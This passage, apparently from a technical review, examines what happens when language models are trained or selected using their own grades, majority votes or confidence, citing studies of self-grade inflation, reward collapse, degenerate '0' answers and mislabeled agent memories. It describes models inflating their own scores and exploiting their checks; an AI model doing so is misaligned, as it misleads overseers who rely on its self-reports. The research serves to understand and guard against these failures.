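Training multiplies the part for the answer and the part for the grade by the same advantage. The part for the answer makes answers that tend to get high grades more likely, which can improve the work as long as the grades track quality. The part for the grade makes a high grade more likely for the same answer. Once every answer gets a 1, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more about answering.

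The lemma identifies the best policy, but training may not reach it. Policy-gradient training reinforces only outputs the model samples, so it can't teach a model to give itself full marks if the model never does so. In practice, full marks are common from the start. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, and every model gave 10 most often. Africa and Ting saw grades inflate when they trained two small models on the models' own grades.

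A penalty on KL divergence can hold the inflation back. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and divergence is

π*(o | q) ∝ π_ref(o | q) × exp(r(o)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and r(o) the reward for output o. Suppose the starting model gives itself a 1 in 1 per cent of cases and otherwise a 0.6, whatever the quality of its answer. With β = 1, the share of perfect grades rises only to 1.5 per cent. With β = 0.1 it rises to 36 per cent, and with β = 0.05 to 97 per cent. If the starting share were 30 per cent, β = 0.1 would be enough to raise it to 96 per cent. The penalty doesn't distinguish a grade that rose because the answer improved from one that rose by itself, so a penalty strong enough to prevent inflation also limits what the model can learn.

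The agent also gains almost nothing by inflating its grade on easy tasks, where honest work can score nearly 1, but it gains a lot on tasks it usually fails. Asking for the grade in a separate session removes the agent's direct control over it, so the lemma then applies only if the agent can find text that reliably gets full marks from the judge.

A better judge reduces random errors and may remove some unusual errors. It does not help if the agent controls the grade, because the agent can judge its work correctly and still report a score of 1.

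### When training changes the judge

A judge that shares the agent's weights changes whenever the agent is trained. Majority-vote reward shows the effect most simply, because the model's answers also determine which answer earns the reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if p is the probability of the majority answer, the best response to one round of rewards raises it to

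p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 40 per cent rises to 64, then 83, then 93. Actual training moves only part of the way in each update, but He and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 100 per cent if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely.

If the 40 per cent answer is wrong and the right one starts at 35 per cent, accuracy falls from 35 per cent to zero. If the 40 per cent answer is right, accuracy rises to 100 per cent. The reward follows the same curve in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell them apart.

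That analysis treats each question separately, but questions also affect one another through the weights they share. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies N questions with two possible answers each, and writes the model's preference on question i as

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i belongs to that question alone, v is a tendency shared by all questions, such as a preference for a certain number, and λ is the strength of v's influence. Each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives it from every question. A small shift in v changes some of the votes, training rewards the changed votes, and those rewards push v further in the same direction. If the model votes over three attempts and is equally confident on every question, this continues until the probability of the preferred answer reaches about 79 per cent, after which the push on v fades.

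The outcome depends on whether the questions settle individually before the shared tendency takes over. More questions slow down the individual settling, so collapse requires more than a critical number of them:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial shared push and G shrinks as the model's initial confidence grows. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Above it, the model gives the same answer to every question and the reward approaches 1, while accuracy falls to whatever that answer happens to score. Ding cautions that initial confidence is no guarantee in a real network, where the links between questions change during training. The theory covers votes rather than written grades. Still, an update that makes a model more generous about one repair could plausibly make it more generous about others.

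Training may also change what a model writes without changing its judgement to match. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then retrained them with different answers. The models switched to writing the new answers, but when asked to check a statement, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. A model that accepts both can't choose between them as a judge. Using a frozen copy as the judge keeps training from changing its judgement, but the copy also keeps any errors it started with.

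### When a self-score can still teach something

A model that learns only from its own scores receives no new information about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can still improve, because it may be able to recognise a good answer that it rarely writes. Training concentrates probability on the answers the model already rates highly, a process they call sharpening. Such improvement is plausible because calculating the probability a model assigns to a given answer is easy, whereas finding its most probable answer can be extremely hard.

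Sharpening improves outcomes only if the highly rated answers are better and the model can produce them often enough. If it writes a working repair once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 will contain one about 0.16 per cent of the time, so even a perfect judge would usually have no working repair to choose. Huang and colleagues prove that filtering answers and training on the best ones works if the starting model gives good answers enough probability. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can succeed when that probability is lower.

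Song and colleagues measure the possible benefit as the generation–verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's answers after weighting them by its own scores, minus their average quality before. If w is the weight and u the true quality, the gap for a task equals

Cov(w, u) / mean(w)

so it is positive exactly when the weights and quality rise together among answers to the same task. Suppose the 100 repairs discussed earlier, of which 25 worked and the agent accepted 76, including 22 working ones, were all attempts at one bug. The covariance would be 0.22 − 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.03, and dividing by 0.76 gives the familiar gain of about four percentage points.

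Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 9 per cent and gained 17 points by filtering its own attempts, but smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. On trivia questions, the gain was below one point for models of every size, including one that answered 41 per cent correctly. Song and colleagues concluded that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little.

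Davidson and colleagues also found a gap for facts. As their models learned the invented facts, they could recognise the correct answers before they could produce them, but the gap usually closed with further training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much has been written about them. The two studies also used different tests. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the correct answer and a false alternative. A model's own wrong answer is probably harder for it to reject, because it already rates that answer as plausible.

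Successful training also shrinks the gap, because the model learns to write what it could previously only recognise. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes training as driven by a similar gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. But it measures both abilities by how uncertain the model is, so a model that grew more confident in its wrong answers would appear to have improved.

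## Training a model on its own grades, votes and confidence

In theory, a model whose reward is its own grade does best by giving itself full marks. Africa and Ting tested whether models learn to do this in training. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so the model saw each one five times.

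Every task had three conditions. In the control condition, the model gave no grade and its reward was its accuracy. In the "honest" condition, it graded its answer, but the reward was still its accuracy. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

On summarisation, grades already exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 without coupling, and coupling widened the gap by about 0.37, to about 0.92. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 with coupling and close to zero or negative without it.

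The figure of 0.92 overstates how badly the models judged their summaries. Accuracy meant ROUGE, a score for the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can use different words from the reference, so Llama's summaries scored only about 0.20 even in the control condition, where ROUGE was the reward. A model that gave such a summary a reasonable-sounding 0.7 would count as inflating its grade by 0.5. Comparing conditions avoids most of this problem. Llama's summaries scored about 0.05 in the selfgrade condition, a quarter of the control figure. If the honest run also scored about 0.20, 0.15 of the extra inflation came from worse summaries and 0.22 from higher grades.

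Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may get reward from both good answers and high grades. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums, and once every grade is close to 1, changing the answers can add little reward.

Other experiments with written verdicts have had mixed results. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 25.7 per cent before training. Training on the true answers raised it to 38.9 per cent, but training on the model's own judgements cut it to 13.4 per cent.

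He and colleagues had more success with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters wrote solutions and then judged whether they were right, and the judgement served as the reward. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checks. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. He and colleagues class this as an external reward because arithmetic has an objective answer, but the judgement still came from the model. Countdown suits this kind of training unusually well because finding the right combination is hard, but checking that 25 × 4 − 3 makes 97 takes one line. Models already trained to follow instructions started from a higher level and depended less on the wording of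 the verification prompt.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority-vote training removes the written grade. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times. Eight answers are right, nine share one wrong answer, and the other three are wrong in different ways. The vote rewards the nine. With group-relative training (GRPO), the advantages are:

| Answer | Count | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
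|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | −0.90 | +1.22 |
| Shared wrong answer | 9 | +1.11 | −0.82 |
| Other wrong answers | 3 | −0.90 | −0.82 |

If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, training on the majority vote makes the right answer less likely. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because the wrong answer wins the vote about 62 per cent of the time with 32 answers and about 96 per cent of the time with 1,000.

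When the most common answer is right, however, the vote gives the same rewards as the true answer, so whether the method works depends on how often that happens. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 16 questions per step and 32 answers to each question. They trained on three sets of problems and tested the model on recent mathematics competitions outside those sets.

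On two training sets, 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and 919 from past rounds of the AIME competition, training on votes reached essentially the same best accuracy as training on true answers. On both of these sets and on DAPO, the hardest set, voting roughly doubled the accuracy of the untrained model. But on DAPO, accuracy under voting peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The peak was 75 per cent of the final performance of training on true answers. Training on votes for more than two passes through MATH also ended in collapse.

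The collapse coincided with a sudden rise in both the reward and the model's divergence from its starting point. Shafayat and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every question, which is the easiest way to make 32 attempts agree.

In other runs, models still reasoned correctly but gave wrong final answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses by Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. It gave "0" as its final answer to both questions, and both responses earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also describes correct reasoning followed by a final answer of 0.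 A developer who read only the reasoning might think the model was learning well.

Changing the training settings delays the collapse but rarely prevents it. He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence, and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of answers per question and penalty for drifting from the starting model. The model eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and even the most stable settings only delayed this to roughly 1,000 steps.

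Some models can train on their own majority votes for much longer than others before the rewards become almost entirely inaccurate. He et al. trained seven models this way and recorded the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1 per cent. OLMo-2-7B lasted 34 steps and Llama-3.1-8B lasted 40, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B lasted 280 and Qwen3-8B lasted 383. Models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers: Qwen3-8B gained 17 points on AIME 2024 and OLMo-2-7B less than half a point. He et al. recommend using this step count to choose a model for reinforcement learning, and say it takes little compute and requires no true answers. But they define reward accuracy as agreement with the true reward, so measuring it their way does require true answers.

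Collapse also depends on the number of training questions. Qwen3-1.7B did not collapse within 600 steps on 32 or 128 questions, but did on 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 held in all three repetitions. This fits Ding's prediction that a shared tendency takes over only above a critical number of questions. Training on 32 questions moved the model about half as far from its starting point as training on 512, which is how He and colleagues explain the difference. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained and tested a model on the same 30 problems from AIME 2024. Once the model settled on one answer per problem, every answer earned the same reward and there was nothing left to learn. A vote among its answers was only modestly more accurate than a vote among the untrained model's answers.

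Easier questions also help, because the most common answer is more often right. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the third of DAPO questions where the most common answer had the largest majority, which they could identify without the true answers. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it was about as accurate as one trained on the full set with true answers.

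Some systems have the model write the questions as well. R-Zero, released in 2025, generates its own problems and labels them by agreement among its answers, so people supply neither the problems nor the labels. This removes the limit on the number of questions. The difficulty of the questions also matters more, because the model's vote is more likely to be wrong on problems hard enough to teach it something.

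### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Models trained on their own majority votes begin to solve new problems on which their majority answer used to be wrong, even though the vote on any single question can only make a model surer of the answer it already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. All the questions in a batch change the same weights, and at the batch sizes they studied, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote on one question therefore does little harm unless the wrong votes on other questions push the weights in the same direction.

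They tested this by calculating the weight update that each of several rewards would produce from the same set of answers. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B. In the last column, 1 means the average update points in the same direction as an update from true answers, 0 means the two are unrelated, and negative values mean it points away. The values are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.

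| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, more reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Reversing a fifth of the rewards at random left the direction intact. Reversing the same share by a fixed rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, nearly destroyed it. If each reward is reversed independently with probability ε, the expected update is

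(1 − 2ε) × G

where G is the update from true rewards. Random errors at a rate of 20 per cent thus shrink the step to 60 per cent of its size but do not turn it.

Errors that resemble one another across questions behave differently. The sideways part of the update, as a share of G, then approaches

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

as the batch grows. Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong vote, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and of the true update for one question, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the true updates line up from one question to the next. If the errors have nothing in common, ρ_e is zero and a large enough batch removes them. If they line up as well as the true updates do and are the same size, wrong votes on 30 per cent of questions leave a sideways push of 0.3 however large the batch. On Qwen3-4B, the errors of the majority vote lined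 up no better than those of a random reward. The expected update from votes matched the true direction, within the margin of error, on all five models Wilson and colleagues examined, including two from the Llama family.

In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update from votes still made the right answer more likely on an estimated 82 per cent of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where it was wrong at the start, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

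Although each step went in a good direction, training on votes worked less well than training on true answers. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 24 points after training on votes and 26 after training on true answers. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose by 2.6 and 9.9 points, respectively. The model trained on votes had mostly learned to give the answer it already gave most often more consistently. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues followed closely, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

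These results are compatible with the collapses because the training was short. It used 5,120 questions (20 steps of 256), while the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ. A habit of answering "0" is also an error that does not average out, because it pushes the model the same way on every question.

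The two groups disagree about whether the votes should come from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues found that votes collected once from the untrained model gave comparable accuracy and more stable training. Wilson and colleagues found that such votes were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but produced much less of the true update. A weaker update is not necessarily a drawback if the aim is to avoid collapse, but neither experiment shows which effect matters more over a long run.

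### Confidence as the reward

Votes require a final answer that a script can compare. Confidence does not. INTUITOR, a method published in 2025, rewards a response c for its self-certainty:

self-certainty(c) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the response, πₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The KL divergence is zero when the model has no preference and grows as its probabilities become more uneven, whether or not the answer is right. With a four-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

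Wilson and colleagues list INTUITOR among the methods reported to recover most, and in some settings all, of the gain from training on true answers. Their own analysis supports a weaker claim. On Qwen3-1.7B, INTUITOR's update had an agreement of 0.90 with the update from true answers, or 0.97 after they controlled for length. On two Llama models trained to follow instructions, the length-controlled figure was between 0.76 and 0.79. The preference for confident answers applies to every question, so its errors do not cancel as a vote's errors do.

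Accuracy can collapse in longer runs. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems with INTUITOR's reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked after 40 to 60 steps, then fell to zero by the end of training at step 340. Its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100, and its uncertainty about which word to use nearly disappeared. Because the reward is averaged over tokens, it doesn't penalize length directly, as a raw log-probability does. But words such as "however" and "suppose", which often introduce a new step of reasoning, are hard to predict and lower the average, so a short, formulaic response can score higher by avoiding them.

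The larger models did no better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 stayed close to its untrained accuracy for 80 steps, but scored zero on two mathematics tests from step 100 onward. That run never showed the early gain that makes INTUITOR attractive, so the settings may have been poorly suited to the method. Qwen3-1.7B declined more gradually and kept about 81 per cent of its peak accuracy after 200 steps.

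Other measures of confidence fail in other ways. He et al. found that rewarding a response's raw probability led to very short responses, while rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, often led the model to pad its responses with repeated, predictable text. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

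INTUITOR's reported success is therefore compatible with the collapses that He and colleagues observed. Confidence can stand in for true answers during a short run on a model whose confident answers are mostly right. It stops working when the model can get more reward by making its text predictable than by solving problems, and the reward keeps rising even as the method fails.

### Methods that delay the collapse

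*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (ICML 2026), a later version of a 2025 paper by Tan, Yuan and colleagues, separates the bias of self-generated rewards into three parts. Noise is the average difference between the reward an answer gets and the one it deserves. Coupling is how closely the reward follows the model's own preferences. Skew compares undeserved rewards for wrong answers with missing rewards for right ones.

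For the 20 answers in the earlier example, the vote gives the wrong reward to the nine shared wrong answers and the eight right ones, so the noise is 17/20, or 0.85. A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the votes: 0.45 for the shared wrong answer, 0.40 for the right one and 0.05 for each of the rest. This cuts the noise to 0.45. The right answer's advantage in GRPO rises from −0.90 to +0.22, but the shared wrong answer's is still higher, at +0.59.

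Tan and colleagues tested which part of the bias harms training by corrupting true rewards in controlled ways while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Strong coupling amplified updates in both directions, so it helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

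Their remedy, called RLER, replaces the single voter with several. In the main experiments, two versions of the model each wrote eight answers per question, in place of sixteen from one model, and the method then worked as follows:

1. The method averages the two versions' vote shares and takes the answer with the largest average as the leading answer. To measure the combined confidence in that answer, it also weights each version's shares by the probabilities the version gave its tokens.
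2. The reward mixes the all-or-nothing vote with the softer rule, and relies more on the vote when the combined confidence in the leading answer is high.
3. If that confidence is low, training uses fewer of the answers that agree with the leader and keeps more of the rarer ones.
4. The two versions train on different questions, so that they stay different from each other, and a final step merges them into one model.

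The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the paper's first version, in per cent. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model's own judgements | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of votes | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
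| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER came within 1.4 points of training on true answers and beat the plain majority vote by 4.5 points, a relative gain of 13.6 per cent. In the ICML version, the relative gain is smaller, at 6.2 per cent over the best method that uses a single model's own rewards. Removing the second model lowered performance more than removing any other component. The softer rule did worse than the plain majority vote, even though it is less noisy when the vote is wrong. This is probably because it also rewards wrong answers when the vote is right.

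Every self-generated reward in the table reduced the share of problems the model could solve within eight attempts. Majority voting raised average accuracy by seven points but lowered this share by nearly eight. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but stopped solving some that it used to solve occasionally. This is a drawback for a developer who plans to sample many drafts and pick the best.

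Joarder and colleagues combine votes with confidence instead of adding a second model. Training on votes leaves the text free to drift as long as the final answers agree, while training on confidence ignores the answer. A response that has to do well on both is harder to fake. For each response, the advantage is

A = 0.5 × (normalised vote share) + 0.5 × (normalised self-certainty)

Normalising each reward within the group before adding them is important, because self-certainty has a larger scale and would otherwise drown out the votes. The method also penalises changes to the 2 per cent of tokens that contribute most to the loss of variety in the model's output. The table gives accuracy after 160 steps, in per cent, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder ones:

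| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH-500, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 3B model | MATH-500, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTUITOR | 22.4 | 22.6 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| Votes and confidence | 69.5 | 46.0 | 82.8 | 60.0 |
| Votes and confidence, with token penalty | 68.3 | 51.6 | 80.7 | 62.4 |
| True answers | 74.9 | 55.2 | 84.9 | 64.4 |

With the token penalty, the method scored two to seven points below training on true answers. Much of its large lead over INTUITOR on the smaller model came from the timing of the comparison, since INTUITOR had peaked long before step 160. On the smaller model, training on votes alone reached a higher peak than the combination, 75.0 per cent on GSM8K at step 60, but its accuracy fell from 71.8 per cent to zero between steps 120 and 140. Combining the two rewards without the penalty delayed this fall to between steps 240 and 260. With the penalty, the smaller model still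 had about 90 per cent of its peak accuracy at step 340.

The main benefit is therefore that the developer has a longer period in which to stop training safely. Joarder and colleagues ran each configuration only once and claim only resistance to collapse. Because nothing in the reward depends on the true answer, a model trained for longer could still learn to satisfy both parts of the reward without answering correctly.

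### Gains that random rewards can also produce

An early rise in accuracy does not prove that the self-score contained useful information. In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, and Wilson and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own runs. Most of the gains described above come from Qwen models. Africa and Ting's runs are the only ones described here that used no Qwen models. Their models' self-grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy, but the experiment also used a different kind of reward.

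A reward that carries no information can still raise a model's scores in several ways. The rule that limits how far each update can change a token's probability may make the model less random, and a less random model often scores better on a single attempt. Training can also teach the model to put its final answer where the marking script looks for it. If the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning, almost any training might bring out answers it has memorised. Tan and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems from scratch to rule out this last possibility, and RLER still beat the best competing self-reward on these problems by 14 points.

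He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 still improved. The votes can't have taught it the right answers to those problems. They may have made it give its most common answer more often in general, which helps on problems where that answer is right. The improvement is hard to explain without some effect like this.

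There is also evidence that votes carry information. When Wilson and colleagues compared updates, a random reward stayed close to zero agreement with the true update at every batch size, while majority voting reached 1, even on the Llama models. But that evidence concerns the direction of an update, and the gains in accuracy come from full training runs. Researchers can isolate the votes' contribution to those gains by training the same model on random rewards for the same number of steps and subtracting the resulting gain. If random rewards add eight points and votes add ten, only two of the ten points are evidence for the votes.

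All of these experiments trained open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the newest from the 2025 Qwen3 family. Nearly all used questions with a short final answer. Joarder and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained models on code. Without the token penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model predicted the output of short programs as well as one trained on true answers, at 41 per cent. This task still requires only a single answer to a single question rather than a long sequence of actions.

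For an agent that repairs bugs, the biggest difference may be the kind of mistakes it makes when judging its own work. If it misjudges each repair for a different reason, the mistakes should largely cancel across a batch, as they did with majority votes. But if it tends to accept any repair that builds without errors, its mistakes would push every update in the same direction and would not cancel. Agents' self-assessments seem to contain mistakes of this second kind. In Advani's tests, model judges favoured transcripts that confidently claimed success, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Training on a reward with that bias would teach the agent to sound confident on every task.

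## Selecting drafts, memories and agent versions by self-score

Self-scores can rise while outcomes stay flat even if the developer never updates the model's weights. The bug-repair agent might revise a patch until it approves the result, save a lesson from the attempt, or run under whichever prompt scored best last week. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that training, selection among outputs and changes to prompts can all exploit the same fault in a judge. If the judge favours long answers, training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the longest drafts, and a prompt search picks an instruction to elaborate.

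### Drafts

The simplest way to use self-scores on drafts is to write several independently and keep the one with the highest score, but this also favours drafts that the judge has overrated. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that a judge's accuracy on standard tests may not reflect how well it selects among drafts, and recommend testing it on that task.

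The other common method is a cycle in which the model writes a draft, a copy of the model criticises and grades it, and the original model revises it. Each draft builds on the last, so the criticism guides the revisions as well as ranking the drafts. But an early mistake can survive every revision. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a paper on solving abstract puzzles, describes this as anchoring to early hypotheses.

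*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested the cycle on 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model graded each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, development of ideas, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay. Each run repeated the cycle five times, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles. Three people then graded each version with the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same run.

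GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell for the last version. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from taking part in the revision cycle.

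The writer and the judge each saw either the last round or the last three. The judge's scores diverged from human judgement when both saw the same number of rounds, and diverged further when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and human judgement was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way. Each condition had only 23 essays, though, so the study could have missed a smaller gap.

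The human scores kept rising along with GPT-3.5's only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human graders saw no improvement after the first revision, or saw the essays get worse in the last few revisions. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the human scores for its later versions rose. Both models are now old. The same model always wrote and judged the essays, so the experiment can't show whether a different judge would have helped. Pan and colleagues also cite a study by Xu and colleagues from the same period, in which self-refinement inflated scores relative to measures based mostly on reference answers. Song later found that a second review in the same session did worse than a fresh one, which fits the same pattern, although that experiment involved no revision.

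Running tests does not solve the problem if the agent writes the tests itself. In Reflexion, the agent wrote up to six unit tests for each programming problem and submitted its code once they passed. The table shows how often those tests were wrong on two sets of short problems, HumanEval and MBPP, in two programming languages. The last two columns give GPT-4's accuracy without and with Reflexion. All figures are percentages.

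| Problems | Wrong, among solutions that passed | Right, among solutions that failed | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 1 | 40 | 80 | 91 |
| MBPP, Python | 16 | 59 | 80 | 77 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 13 | 37 | 60 | 68 |
| MBPP, Rust | 16 | 51 | 71 | 75 |

In Python, the false-pass rate was 1.4 per cent on HumanEval and 16.3 per cent on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy on MBPP Python to these false passes, which make the agent submit broken code too early. That can't be the whole explanation, because false passes were about as common on MBPP Rust, where accuracy rose. The MBPP Python tests also rejected the most working code, and each rejection sent the agent back to change a correct solution.

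The first column of percentages gives the share of passing solutions that are wrong. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that pass, can be much higher. Suppose the MBPP Python tests passed 80 solutions out of 100. About 13 of the 80 would be wrong, and so would about eight of the 20 that failed. The tests would have accepted 13 of the 21 wrong solutions, or roughly 60 per cent.

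Reflection worked better with tests, even flawed ones, than without them. On the 50 hardest Rust problems, an agent that reflected on its code without running tests solved 52 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-4 alone. The agent couldn't tell when its code already worked, so it kept editing and broke some of it. Tests without written reflection left accuracy at 60 per cent, and using both raised it to 68 per cent. Each 8-point difference from GPT-4 alone amounts to only four problems.

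### Memories

Unlike a draft, a memory can affect many tasks. Suppose the bug-repair agent makes an error message disappear without fixing its cause and judges the repair a success. It saves the lesson "when this error appears, catch it and continue". A week later it retrieves the lesson for a similar bug, hides the error again and records another success, so it now has two memories supporting a method that fixed neither bug.

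Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a memory of this kind for agents that browse websites and repair software. It works as follows:

1. The agent searches its memory for earlier tasks similar to the current one and adds the matching lessons to its instructions.
2. It attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the request and the transcript, and labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing the right answer.
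4. The system extracts strategies to reuse from successes and pitfalls to avoid from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation.
5. It adds the new lessons to the memory and keeps all the old ones.

A wrong label can therefore reverse the advice, turning a mistake into a recommended strategy or a sound method into a warning.

The memory still raised the success rate on WebArena's website tasks, from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7 to 46.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, the two Gemini models gained between three and five percentage points. The benchmarks' own checks determined these success rates, not the agents' self-scores. Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0 per cent without memory, 46.5 per cent with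 lessons from successes only and 49.7 per cent with lessons from both successes and failures.

The labels behind those lessons were often wrong. On the shopping tasks, the judge agreed with the true outcome 72.7 per cent of the time. The agent succeeded on about half of these tasks, so labelling every attempt a success would have been right about half the time. If the judge erred equally often in both directions, more than a quarter of the lessons stored as successful strategies came from failed attempts.

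Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the judge's errors mattered by replacing its labels with the true ones, then reversing a fixed share of them at random. The agent's success rate was similar whether 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the labels were right, and highest when all of them were. Some lessons may be useful whatever the label, since a failed attempt can still reveal where a shop lists its past orders. The agent can also ignore advice that doesn't suit the current page.

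However, reversing labels at random is a mild test, because systematic errors could do more harm, as with wrong votes in training. A judge that scores confident wording higher would repeatedly label the same kind of failure as success, and the resulting lessons would reinforce one another.

### Games with hidden rewards

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *S³Gym*, recorded self-scores and true rewards side by side while agents learned from experience. The benchmark has seven text-based games:

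- Chess, which here means predicting where pieces with hidden movement rules will go next
- Minesweeper
- Nullify, in which the player combines numbers until they cancel to zero
- Tetris
- Snake
- Plants vs. Zombies, a game of defending a lawn
- Trust Evolution, in which the player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with an opponent or cheat

With every move, the agent stated the reward it expected that move to earn, so its self-score was a prediction made before it saw the result. The software then showed the agent the new state of the game but hid the true reward.

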